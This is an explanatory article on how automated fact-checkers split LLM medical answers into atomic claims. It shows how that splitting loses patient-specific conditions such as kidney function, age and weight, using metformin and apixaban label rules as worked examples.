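# Medical claims that depend on the patient, and what is lost when answers are checked claim by claim

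## How a medical answer is split into claims and checked

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a medical question with several paragraphs of text. Long answers often mix right and wrong statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Automated fact-checkers therefore check smaller pieces. First, in a step called decomposition, a program (usually another LLM) splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each make one assertion. Then a verifier, which may be an LLM or a person, decides separately for each claim whether the evidence backs it. A claim that passes gets the verdict "supported".

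Researchers call this procedure decompose-then-verify. Most current fact-checking pipelines derive from FActScore, according to *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). FActScore dates from 2023, and its makers first tried it on short biographies. The procedure is now also used on medical answers, which pose a difficulty that biographies mostly don't, because much medical advice is right for some patients and wrong for others.

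### Splitting the answer

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an atomic claim as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Later definitions add that the sentence must make sense alone. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which splits general-knowledge answers in Chinese, calls this context independence, which means a checker must be able to judge the claim without the surrounding text. It also requires semantic integrity, meaning that the claim keeps enough information to rule out any conflict with the sentence it came from. The more finely an answer is split, the harder it is to meet both requirements.

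*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the step with a real question from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where verified doctors answer the public. A massage therapist with cysts in both wrists asks how long it would take to recover from having them removed. In one sentence of its reply, the chatbot writes that most surgeons advise four to eight weeks off from physically demanding jobs, such as massage therapy, after "the surgery". The LLM splits this sentence into two atomic claims. The first is that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off from such jobs after ganglion removal surgery (a ganglion is a kind of cyst), and the second is that massage therapy is a high-demand physical job. The LLM took the name of the operation from the surrounding text. Adding the context a claim needs to be understood alone is called decontextualisation.

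Some sentences, such as expressions of sympathy and remarks about the conversation itself, contain nothing to check. Facts about the patient also need separate handling. No guideline records that a particular woman is 54 and has an irregular heartbeat, so a verifier with only guidelines might well mark that statement false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) have their LLM tag every claim as either a guideline fact or patient-specific, and the pipeline looks up only the guideline facts. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) let the verifier consult the patient's question as a further source. Both methods keep true statements about the patient from being wrongly marked false, but a tag cannot establish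 whether a guideline fact applies to that patient.

### Testing each claim

Huang and colleagues try three ways for the verifier to check a claim. In the simplest, it labels the claim true or false using only what it learned in training. In the second, it checks the claim against a reference text, in this case the doctor's original reply, which an LLM had expanded into the chatbot answer. In the third, a search program retrieves the ten passages most relevant to the claim from a medical library of research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work, and the verifier checks the claim against those passages.

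To retrieve evidence, a program in the Munich system cuts cancer guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the atomic claim in the same way and picks the seven passages whose lists, treated as directions in space, are closest to the claim's. The verifier sees only those seven passages, so a true claim can fail the check if the search misses the relevant ones.

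This happens often enough to change the results. When Huang and colleagues split 300 answers with their own method, the share of claims that passed ranged from 70% with retrieved passages to 96% when OpenBioLLM, an LLM with extra medical training, relied on its own knowledge. OpenBioLLM also passed most of the badly formed claims that other splitting methods produced, which suggests that it was too lenient. Checking against retrieved passages, however, failed true claims when no relevant passage was found. In the massage therapist's case, the verifier returned "false" because the passages gave no general recommendation of four to eight weeks, although nothing in them contradicted the claim.

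Whether a claim is "supported" therefore depends on the source as well as the claim. Min and colleagues define a claim as supported if a source that users trust backs it, whether or not the claim is true.

### The score

From the verdicts comes a single number, the supported claims divided by all claims. Min and colleagues write it as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

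where $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ the list of its atomic claims and $C$ the source. The term after the sum sign is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. If an answer yields eight atomic claims and the verifier finds six of them supported, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. To grade a model, they average this over all the questions that the model does not decline to answer.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, repeats these assumptions. The second fits medicine poorly, since the answer scores 0.75 whether the two failed claims concern the colour of a tablet or the dose. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *K-QA*, a set of real patient questions with physicians' answers, and have doctors mark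 each statement as either essential or nice to have.

The score also does not measure what an answer leaves out. An answer with three correct claims and no mention of a dangerous interaction gets a perfect score, because the missing warning is not on the list of claims to check.

The score also depends on the method used to split the answers into claims. On the same 300 answers, FActScore's own method produced about 29 claims per answer, that of Huang and colleagues about 12, and a third tool, VeriScore, about 4. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the average scores were 32%, 77% and 82%, respectively. A score therefore means little unless the splitter, the source and the verifier are reported with it.

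### Why medicine took up the method

Medical answers are long, and the people qualified to judge them are expensive. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected 800 LLM answers to 200 medical questions. An LLM split the answers into statements, and the researchers removed those that nobody could verify, leaving 15,970, or about 20 per answer. Eighteen medical experts judged these statements and several other things. The study needed 80,502 annotations, more than most developers could repeat each time a model changes.

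In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) measured how long fact-checking takes. Three pharmacists checked one chatbot answer, written for a young woman who takes an acne drug and thinks she may be pregnant. They found 16 claims and took 18 minutes on average, including the search for sources. GPT-4o found 13 claims and took 42 seconds. At the pharmacists' pace, one expert would need about 300 hours to check the statements that Kim and colleagues collected. However, the comparison covers a single answer, and the other LLM in the study took 33 minutes, longer than the pharmacists.

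Writing a reference answer for every question and comparing the chatbot's answer with it is even slower. For K-QA, physicians spent roughly 400 hours writing answers to 201 questions. Splitting those answers into statements took about 30 more hours, with GPT-4 proposing the splits and doctors correcting them. Checking claims against existing guidelines requires no handwritten answer, which is much of its appeal for open questions from the public, where no agreed answer exists.

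The other advantage is that each verdict can be traced to one place in a source. The answers in the Munich study split into a median of seven atomic claims, and for each claim an LLM picks the most relevant guideline passage. Its first choice was the right passage in 75% of cases, and its top three included the right one in 92%. A doctor who doubts a sentence can read the passage, which a single grade for the whole answer would not allow. Masimov and colleagues store the verdict, the passage and the verifier's reason for every claim they check. They used this record to audit the verifier and found that only about half of the claims it had flagged were real errors.

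Verdicts on single claims also make it possible to correct an answer. In the Munich pipeline, an LLM rewrites each claim that fails and the verifier tests the new version, repeating this up to three times before the LLM puts the corrected claims back into the answer. This uses about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses claim-by-claim checks in training, to reward a medical model for correctness. A wrong verdict in training does more harm than misgrading one answer, since it can teach the model to repeat the mistake.

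### From biographies to advice

FActScore was first used on biographies rather than medical answers. In 2023 Min and colleagues asked three LLM products for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the atomic claims against Wikipedia. They chose biographies because these contain specific facts that leave little room for opinion, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. The human check cost about four dollars per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%, though newer models have long since replaced the versions tested.

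Min and colleagues then built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. Those scores are averages over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel. They cautioned that the tool is not perfect on individual claims, which are what a patient with a single answer depends on. They also warned against using the method where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict.

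Most sentences in a biography can be checked on their own. Huang and colleagues give the example "Michael Collins was a pilot". Once a verifier knows which Michael Collins the sentence is about, one encyclopedia page is enough to check it, whoever is asking. Even in biographies, the 2023 annotators set some claims aside because they depended on an earlier statement that had failed the check, but these cases did not undermine the method.

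The sentences that Huang and colleagues quote from medical answers are hard to check for different reasons. "Ice is good for this situation" can be judged true or false only by a reader who knows the situation. "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" gives advice for a case that may never arise. "I recommend you take ibuprofen" can't be checked against a textbook alone, because whether "you" should take it depends on the person's other illnesses and drugs. A program can rewrite the sentence as a general statement about ibuprofen and look that up, but the person asked about their own case.

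### An invented example

The following question and answer, including the dose, are invented for illustration only. A person writes to a chatbot: "I am 68 and have type 2 diabetes, and my last eGFR was 27. How do I start metformin?" The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is the usual blood-test measure of kidney function, in mL/min/1.73 m², and 27 is far below normal.

The chatbot replies: "Metformin is a medicine for type 2 diabetes and reduces the amount of glucose the liver releases. If your kidneys work normally, the usual starting dose is 500 mg twice a day with meals. Nausea and diarrhoea are common at first and often pass within a few weeks."

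Take the first sentence only. An LLM splits it into two atomic claims:

- Metformin is a medicine for type 2 diabetes.
- Metformin reduces the amount of glucose that the liver releases.

Each of the two claims makes one assertion and makes sense without the conversation, and together they contain everything in the original sentence. A search for either would bring up a passage on how the drug works, and the verifier would mark both as supported. The verdicts would be the same if the person were 30 and had healthy kidneys. Anyone who doubts them can read the passage. The method works as its designers intended for sentences of this kind.

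Iqbal and colleagues point out that other medical statements can be true in general but wrong for the patient who asked. A checker that tests such a statement without the facts about that patient can mark it as supported and miss the error.

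## Clinical claims that hold for some patients and not others

In the invented conversation, the chatbot gives the usual starting dose of metformin as 500 mg twice a day with meals. This matches a current US drug label (the official prescribing information), A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026). Under the same label, however, nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take metformin at any dose. The person asking has an eGFR of 27, so the dose is wrong for them, although it is right for most people who start metformin.

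The truth of a clinical claim can depend on the patient as well as on the claim, so it is a function $T(c, p)$ of a claim $c$ and a patient $p$. "Metformin is a medicine for type 2 diabetes" is true for every patient, but "A starting dose of 500 mg twice a day is suitable" is true for some patients and false for others. The facts that make the difference, called conditions here, can concern the patient's body, the dose, the reason for treatment or the situation.

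### Kinds of condition

In the metformin example, the claim depends on kidney function. The kidneys remove metformin from the blood, so the drug can accumulate when they work poorly. It may then cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactate that is very rare but often fatal without prompt treatment, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016). The US label rules metformin out below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes it and their eGFR falls below 45, it advises doctors to weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk. Two people with an eGFR of 40 can therefore need different advice if one wants to start metformin and the other has taken it for ten years.

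The advice on metformin also depends on how kidney function is measured. US labels once set the limit by blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out. The US Food and Drug Administration revised the warnings to use eGFR, which is calculated from creatinine and factors such as age and sex (FDA, 2016). With the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL gives an eGFR of about 69 for a man of 30 and about 38 for a woman of 80. Under the current US label, the man could start metformin, but starting it is not recommended at the woman's eGFR.

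Advice to take a drug can be right for a patient one day and wrong the next. According to EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016), patients who become dehydrated, for example through severe vomiting or diarrhoea, should stop metformin for a short time and speak to their doctor.

A rule may also combine several facts. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, often take apixaban (Eliquis), which makes the blood clot less easily and so helps to prevent strokes. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the US label for apixaban, sets the dose for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the kind without certain heart-valve problems, at 5 mg twice a day. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

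- age 80 or over
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

If $A$, $W$ and $S$ stand for the three characteristics, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the lower dose applies when

$$A + W + S \geq 2$$

A woman of 82 who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 scores 1 and takes 5 mg. If she weighed 58 kg, she would score 2 and take 2.5 mg. A man of 60 who weighs 85 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0 takes 5 mg, although his kidneys work worse than hers. The rules "people over 80 take the lower dose" and "people with poor kidney function take the lower dose" are therefore both wrong, because each is based on only one of the factors that determine the dose.

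The two-of-three rule depends on why the drug is given. For a blood clot in a leg or lung, the US dose is 10 mg twice a day for seven days and then 5 mg twice a day, with no reduction for age or weight. After a hip or knee replacement, it is 2.5 mg twice a day, for 35 days after a hip operation and 12 days after a knee operation. Patients who have had at least six months of treatment for a clot also take 2.5 mg twice a day, to prevent another. The sentence "The recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice a day" is therefore correct for three groups, and only the heading above it in the label shows which group it applies to.

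The most important detail of a methotrexate dose is how often the patient takes it. Adults with rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week. Some patients have died after taking the weekly dose every day by mistake, so an otherwise accurate statement of the dose is dangerous if it leaves out "a week".

Doctors often grade liver disease on the Child-Pugh scale, from A (mild) to C (severe). Under the US apixaban label, patients in class A need no change of dose and patients in class C should not take the drug. The label gives no dose for class B, because these patients may already have clotting problems and doctors have little experience treating them with apixaban. The label therefore doesn't support any claim that a particular dose is right for class B.

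Whether a claim about a drug in pregnancy holds often depends on how many weeks pregnant the patient is. ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood-pressure drugs, can harm the fetus in the second and third trimesters, and US labels carry a prominent warning to stop them as soon as a woman learns that she is pregnant. Since 2020, the FDA has advised women to avoid non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen from about week 20, because they can damage the baby's kidneys. If a doctor considers one necessary between weeks 20 and 30, the FDA advises using the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. From week 30, NSAIDs can also cause a blood vessel near the baby's heart to close too early.

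Age can change both the dose and whether a patient should take the drug. Aspirin is an ordinary treatment for fever in adults, but children and teenagers with flu or chickenpox should not take it because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver. Metformin tablets are for people aged 10 and over, and the maximum daily dose in the US is 2,550 mg for adults but 2,000 mg for children. The US apixaban label now covers treating clots in children from birth, with doses based on weight, but covers atrial fibrillation only in adults.

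A second illness can also rule out a drug that suits most people with the first. Propranolol, a beta-blocker for high blood pressure and other conditions, can narrow the airways, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication. The apixaban label advises against the drug for people with artificial heart valves, in whom it has not been studied, and for people with a severe form of antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, in whom it may increase the risk of clots.

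### The logical form

Let $K(p)$ mean that patient $p$ meets the condition and $C(p)$ that the advice is right for $p$. The conditional claim and the claim without its condition are then

$$\forall p\,\bigl(K(p) \rightarrow C(p)\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall p\; C(p)$$

"If your kidneys work normally, start with 500 mg" means that the advice is right for every patient whose kidneys work normally, while "start with 500 mg" means that it is right for every patient. The second sentence implies the first, but not the reverse, so anyone who drops the condition has added a claim that the original sentence did not contain.

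The chatbot's sentence, which began with "if your kidneys work normally", remains true for the person with an eGFR of 27, but it doesn't answer their question because it covers only people with normal kidney function. Inferring from it that this person must avoid metformin would be a logical error called denying the antecedent. That conclusion comes from a separate rule, that nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take the drug. A safe answer often needs one rule for patients who meet the condition and another for those who don't.

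In practice, $K$ usually consists of several facts. For the starting dose of metformin, it includes at least having type 2 diabetes, being old enough, having adequate kidney function and not being allergic to the drug. Writers mention the conditions they expect to matter and leave out the rest, so even a carefully worded claim can depend on conditions it doesn't state.

In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle describes the error of dropping a qualifier. He lists among the common fallacies the confusion of what is true in a certain respect with what is true without qualification. One of his examples is wealth, which is good, but not for a fool who uses it badly. Restoring the words "for a fool" removes the apparent contradiction that wealth is both good and not good. The Latin name for the fallacy is *secundum quid*, "in a certain respect". Later textbooks also warn against the opposite error,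 applying a general rule to a case that is an exception to it. In medicine, a writer may make the first error by turning advice for people with healthy kidneys into advice for everyone, and a reader with failing kidneys may then make the second by applying it to themselves.

Official documents omit qualifiers too. The full dosing section of the US apixaban label recommends 5 mg twice a day "for most patients" with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, but the summary on the first page leaves out those three words. The next line of the summary gives the exception for older, lighter patients and those with high creatinine, so a doctor who reads on misses nothing. But someone who copies only the dose line has an unqualified dose from an official source.

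### Generic sentences and default rules

Much medical writing makes claims without stating conditions and relies on the reader to know that there are exceptions. *Rates of Metformin Use in Stage 3b Chronic Kidney Disease Rose After FDA Label Change* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) opens by stating that metformin is the consensus first-line medication for type 2 diabetes. The next sentence is about people with kidney disease, for whom US labels had long ruled it out. A doctor would read the second sentence as an exception to the first, not a contradiction of it.

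Linguists and philosophers call a sentence of the first kind a generic. It has no word such as "all" or "most", and a few exceptions do not make it false. "Birds fly" is true although penguins don't. Some generics are accepted even though they don't hold in most cases. A standard example in philosophy is "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which people accept although very few mosquitoes carry it. Similarly, doctors accept "metformin causes lactic acidosis" as a reason for caution although hardly any patient on the drug has the reaction. The truth of a generic therefore does not establish that the statement is true, or even probably true, of a given patient.

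People still use generics to reach conclusions about individuals, and usually they have to. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described this kind of reasoning in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). A default rule permits a conclusion as long as nothing known stands in its way. For apixaban, the rule might look like this:

$$\frac{F(p) : \neg E(p)}{D(p)}$$

Here $F(p)$ means that the patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, $E(p)$ that an exception applies, and $D(p)$ that the dose is 5 mg twice a day. If the doctor knows $F(p)$, and $\neg E(p)$ is consistent with everything else the doctor knows, the rule lets the doctor conclude $D(p)$ without proving that no exception applies. In the standard example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

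With a default rule, a new fact can cancel a conclusion even though all the earlier facts remain true, which cannot happen in ordinary deduction. The US apixaban label has several layers of exceptions, so the advice can change more than once as a doctor learns more about a patient. Each row of the following table adds a fact to those above it.

| What the doctor learns | Advice under the US label |
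|---|---|
| The patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | 5 mg twice a day |
| She is 82 | 5 mg twice a day |
| She weighs 58 kg | 2.5 mg twice a day |
| She needs ritonavir, an antiviral drug | Avoid taking the two drugs together |

Ritonavir strongly slows the removal of apixaban from the body. Patients taking 5 mg or 10 mg of apixaban twice a day can halve the dose when they take such a drug, but patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. The antibiotic clarithromycin belongs to the same group of drugs, but studies of blood levels suggest that patients taking it don't need to change their apixaban dose. If the woman needed clarithromycin instead of ritonavir, she would stay on 2.5 mg.

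A doctor who knows only the diagnosis has good reason to conclude that the dose is 5 mg, and no row in the table corrects a mistake in the row above. The doctor would be wrong to stop at that answer when the patient has already mentioned her age and weight, or to take missing information as evidence that no exception applies.

### General correctness and patient correctness

A verdict of "correct" can mean two things. A claim has general correctness if it is right as a general medical statement, allowing for the usual exceptions. It has patient correctness if it is right for the particular patient. Iqbal and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark, where people labelled each passage of a medical answer once in general and once in context.

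The annotators' written instructions include an example about clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors generally reserve for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. The claim is that starting clozapine requires a two-week trial. An annotator could mark it true in general, if a short first trial is medically reasonable, but false for a patient with treatment-resistant illness who needs a longer trial.

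The two judgements can differ in either direction. The next table applies the US label to four claims for the 82-year-old, 58 kg woman with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, before she needs any other drug.

| Claim | In general | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban reduces the risk of stroke in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Right | Right |
| The dose for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day | Right | Wrong |
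| The dose for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 2.5 mg twice a day | Wrong | Right |
| People with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation take apixaban once a day | Wrong | Wrong |

The second claim is the dangerous one for this patient, because she would take twice the recommended amount of a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The third also matters, because a checker that uses only the general dose would reject advice that suits her, and "correcting" the answer on that basis would make it worse.

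A claim that is true of all patients is true of the person asking, so a claim that is right in general but wrong for that person must either be a generalization with exceptions or be missing a condition. A claim can also be right for that person but wrong in general, if it states a special case as the rule. In both cases, a writer can fix the claim by adding the condition. For example, "The dose is 2.5 mg twice a day for people with at least two of the three characteristics" is right in general and gives this woman the right dose.

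Patient correctness also depends on what the patient has disclosed. Iqbal and colleagues define context as the information in the question and in earlier parts of the same answer, which is sensible because annotators have nothing else to go on. But if the 68-year-old had left out the eGFR of 27, the starting dose of metformin would have looked right for the patient as described and still been wrong for the actual person. An annotator or a program can normally judge only whether a claim is correct for the patient as described, which is a weaker standard than being correct for the actual patient.

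### Other reasons why a claim may fail

Some claims that cause trouble for a checker are false whatever else is true of the patient. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a statement that a platelet count of 119,000 per cubic millimetre is within normal limits. Platelets are blood cells that help to form clots, and the normal range starts at 150,000.

Other claims, like the earlier one that ice is good for "this situation", do not make clear what they refer to. Iqbal and colleagues give the example "Option B is the correct answer", where option B was to start clozapine. A claim that leaves out a condition looks complete, but readers cannot tell what these claims mean until the missing words are supplied. The full claim may then turn out to be true for everyone, false for everyone or dependent on the patient.

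A claim can also be uncertain because evidence is missing. According to the US apixaban label, the usual dose gives people on dialysis blood levels similar to those in the main trial of the drug. That trial did not include people on dialysis, and nobody knows whether they would have a similar reduction in strokes or a similar risk of bleeding. Another trial might answer this, but knowing one such patient's age, weight and medical history would not.

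Some claims also depend on what the patient wants. GPnotebook, a reference site for UK doctors, lists two reasons to switch from standard metformin to a slow-release version: the patient does not tolerate the standard tablets, or the patient prefers the slow-release version. Intolerance is a condition that a doctor can find out about and record, but preference is a choice, and two people with identical medical records may reasonably choose differently. "You should switch" therefore cannot be right for either of them until somebody has asked which version they prefer.

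These problems differ in what information would settle the claim. A claim depends on the patient if settling it takes the age, kidney function, illnesses or drugs of the person asking. The reference is unclear if it takes the earlier part of the conversation, the evidence is uncertain if it takes better research, and the claim is a matter of preference if it takes the patient's own wishes. One sentence can have several of these problems. For example, "It's safe for you" doesn't name the treatment, depends on the patient, and may rest on limited evidence.

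### When regulators set different thresholds

Official sources can disagree about where a limit lies, so the facts about a patient don't always settle whether a claim is right, although the definition of patient correctness assumes they do. For example, the US label advises against starting metformin in someone with an eGFR of 38. In the European Union, a 2016 EMA review concluded that people with values from 30 to 59 can use the drug at an adapted dose. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports the resulting maximum daily doses as 2,000 mg for values from 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg for values from 30 to 44. Product information from NAFDAC (2024), Nigeria's drug regulator, gives the same maximum doses and adds that the starting dose should be at most half the maximum. "You can start metformin at 500 mg a day" is therefore wrong for this patient under the US label but right under the European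 rules.

The answer has also changed over time. Before 2016, the US label ruled out metformin for people with an eGFR between 30 and 60, although professional guidelines supported its use. In a study that Penn Medicine described at the time, between 48% and 57% of patients in that range were taking it. Two checkers could give opposite verdicts on the same claim about the same person if one used the old label and the other used the new one.

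The answers for apixaban vary even more. A man of 65 with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation who weighs 75 kg and has a serum creatinine of 3.9 mg/dL has a creatinine clearance, another estimate of kidney function, of about 20 mL/min. Under the US label he has only one of the three characteristics, so the dose is 5 mg twice a day. EMA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, the European label, adds a rule that patients with a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min should take 2.5 mg twice a day. Under MedsInfo's *Australian PI*, the Australian product information, he should not take the drug at all, because it is contraindicated below 25 mL/min. The three answers differ even though each label's rule is precise.

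The definition can accommodate this if it names the authority. The function $T(c, p)$ becomes $T(c, p, g)$, where $g$ is the guideline or label in force at a given place and date. Whether a claim is right for this patient then has a definite answer under, for example, the US label of April 2025, though it still has none if no authority is named. This is a real concession, because people who ask a chatbot want to know what is right for them and may not care which agency's rule applies. An honest answer would tell the man that regulators disagree.

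Some claims near a disputed limit are still not a matter of opinion. US and European rules differ on whether a patient with an eGFR of 30 to 45 can start metformin, but under both, nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take it. That includes the person in the invented conversation, whose eGFR is 27.

### When benefit may outweigh risk

Doctors distinguish an absolute contraindication, which rules a treatment out, from a relative one, which is a reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. An absolute contraindication fits the logical form above, because meeting it is enough to make the advice wrong, but a relative one fits less easily. On the US metformin label, the limit of 30 is absolute, while a fall below 45 in someone already taking the drug is only a reason to review the treatment.

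Suppose that the eGFR of a patient on metformin has fallen to 40, and a chatbot tells the patient to stay on the drug. The label does not settle whether that is right. A simple way to represent the decision is that continuing is right when

$$b(p) > r(p)$$

where $b(p)$ is the expected benefit to the patient and $r(p)$ the expected harm. The eGFR of 40 raises $r(p)$, but so do other risk factors that the label lists, including heavy drinking, liver disease and age of 65 or over. The benefit depends on how well the drug controls the patient's blood sugar and what the alternatives are. Few patients would put all of this in a question, and the label contains no formula for combining it. How much a patient minds a small risk of serious harm also matters, so preference comes in as well.

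Some claims can still be right for such a patient. "Your kidney function is a reason to review whether you should stay on metformin" is right for someone whose eGFR has fallen to 40. The label and the known facts don't fully support either "you must stop metformin now" or "you can safely carry on", so the reasonable verdict on either is "undetermined". A verifier that can answer only "true" or "false" has to guess in such cases, whereas the annotators working for Iqbal and colleagues could mark a statement as ambiguous when they could not determine whether it was correct.

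Countries also differ on which contraindications are absolute. In Australia, apixaban is contraindicated for anyone taking ritonavir, while in the US a patient on 5 mg of apixaban twice a day can take both drugs if the apixaban dose is halved. A verifier can identify the problem for an Australian patient from the drug combination alone, but for an American patient it also needs the current apixaban dose, which the patient may not have mentioned.

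## How splitting an answer removes its conditions

The chatbot's sentence about the starting dose of metformin was accurate because it opened with "If your kidneys work normally". An LLM that splits the sentence can easily leave those words out and keep only "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day". Someone who reads that claim alone cannot tell that a condition is missing.

How a condition is lost depends mostly on where it appeared. It may have been in the sentence that the LLM splits, elsewhere in the answer, or only in the patient's question.

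### Conditions in the answer

In the simplest case, the condition and the advice that depends on it are in the same sentence. Huang and colleagues applied FActScore's splitting method to a message in which a chatbot told a patient that, if the tests they wanted were rare or uncommon, the doctor might suggest a specialist. GPT-4o-mini, the LLM that did the splitting, produced the claims "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". These claims state the condition as fact and the referral without its condition, although a sentence of the form "if K, then C" implies neither K nor C.

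The same treatment of the metformin sentence gives two claims:

- Your kidneys work normally.
- The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day with meals.

The first is false for a person with an eGFR of 27, and the second gives a dose that this person should not take.

Splitting can also remove conditions that don't begin with "if". In their written guide for annotators, Huang and colleagues use a sentence saying that many people whose doctors have told them they have low fertility may still be able to conceive. After the split, the claim is that in many cases "individuals may still be able to conceive", with no mention of low fertility. An "unless" clause can be lost too, so that "You can take ibuprofen for the pain unless you are more than 20 weeks pregnant" becomes "You can take ibuprofen for the pain".

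FActScore gives the LLM one sentence at a time, so the LLM does not receive any condition stated in the previous sentence. Suppose the chatbot had written, "This applies only if your kidneys work normally. The usual starting dose is 500 mg twice a day." The LLM would receive the second sentence without the condition about kidney function.

Showing the LLM the whole answer helps, but not always. In one example from Yahoo Answers, somebody asks for the quickest way to lose weight. The reply mentions starving and laxatives, then adds that the writer does not recommend this. Huang and colleagues' own method, MedScore, shows the LLM the full reply, but the LLM still left out the warning when it extracted the claim "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss". Their table of examples lists this claim without marking an error.

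Rules that combine several facts can break in a different way. The US label for apixaban, for example, gives patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation the lower dose only if at least two of three characteristics apply. An LLM that looks for the shortest possible claims may write one for each characteristic:

- Patients aged 80 or over take 2.5 mg twice a day.
- Patients who weigh 60 kg or less take 2.5 mg twice a day.
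- Patients with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more take 2.5 mg twice a day.

Each characteristic is now enough by itself, so the three claims together amount to a different rule:

$$A + W + S \geq 2 \quad \text{has become} \quad A + W + S \geq 1$$

Three yes-or-no characteristics can combine in eight ways. The lower dose is recommended in four of them under the label, but in seven under the three separate claims. Someone following the claims would therefore give an 82-year-old man with normal weight and creatinine half the dose that the label recommends.

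Splitting an answer can also remove the reasoning expressed by words such as "because" and "so". Iqbal and colleagues point out that a checker that rewrites "A because B" as separate claims can miss an error when both parts are plausible but the link between them is not. For example, a chatbot might say, "Your eGFR of 27 is low, so you should start metformin at a reduced dose." An LLM could split this into "An eGFR of 27 is low" and "Some people with reduced kidney function take a lower dose of metformin". Both claims are right under European rules, but the chatbot was wrong to infer a reduced dose from this patient's eGFR, because the patient should not take metformin at all.

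Such links are common in medical answers. Annotators for Iqbal and colleagues regrouped 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 larger units, and more than a fifth of these units were chains of causes or conditions, or conclusions with their reasons.

### Facts about the person who asked

Much of what a checker needs to know about a patient is in the question. In the AskDocs data that Huang and colleagues used, questions average 12.3 sentences and chatbot answers 6.7. The massage therapist with cysts in her wrists also gives her age and weight, mentions asthma, allergies and Ménière's disease (a disorder of the inner ear), and lists four medicines. Of these details, the answer repeats only her job. The omission probably does no harm here, because the answer is about time off work after a small operation, but it would if the answer had recommended a painkiller. In the metformin conversation, the eGFR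 of 27 appears only in the question.

Systems differ in whether they give the LLM the question. Zhang and colleagues define splitting as a function $D(q, r)$ of the question $q$ and the answer $r$, and their annotators could read both. For the AskDocs answers, Huang and colleagues gave the LLM the rest of the chatbot's answer as context but not the patient's question. They added the question only for the Yahoo data.

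Advice addressed to one person creates another problem. Textbooks and research abstracts contain few commands, so Huang and colleagues have the LLM turn commands into statements, which a verifier can look up much more easily. "Take ibuprofen for pain" becomes "ibuprofen is helpful for pain". The new statement is about people in general and covers only whether the drug relieves pain, whereas the original advice was right only if the benefit to that patient outweighed the risk. Ibuprofen also relieves pain in a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant, but she should avoid it.

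Zhang and colleagues avoid this rewriting by leaving out instructions and opinions. This loses little in their general-knowledge answers, where only 64 of 2,907 sentences were instructions and 258 were opinions. In a medical answer, the instruction is often the sentence the patient will act on, and if it is left out, nobody checks it.

Many systems also discard statements about the patient. Huang and colleagues, for example, class "you are experiencing pain" as unverifiable. This is reasonable for a statement that stands alone, but such statements often supply the condition for the advice beside them. In one of their chatbot answers, a patient learns that they don't need immunoglobulin (ready-made antibodies) because they had their main tetanus vaccinations as a child. If an LLM discarded the vaccination history as a personal detail and generalized the rest, the remaining claim would be "People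 with a wound do not need immunoglobulin", which also covers people who never had those vaccinations.

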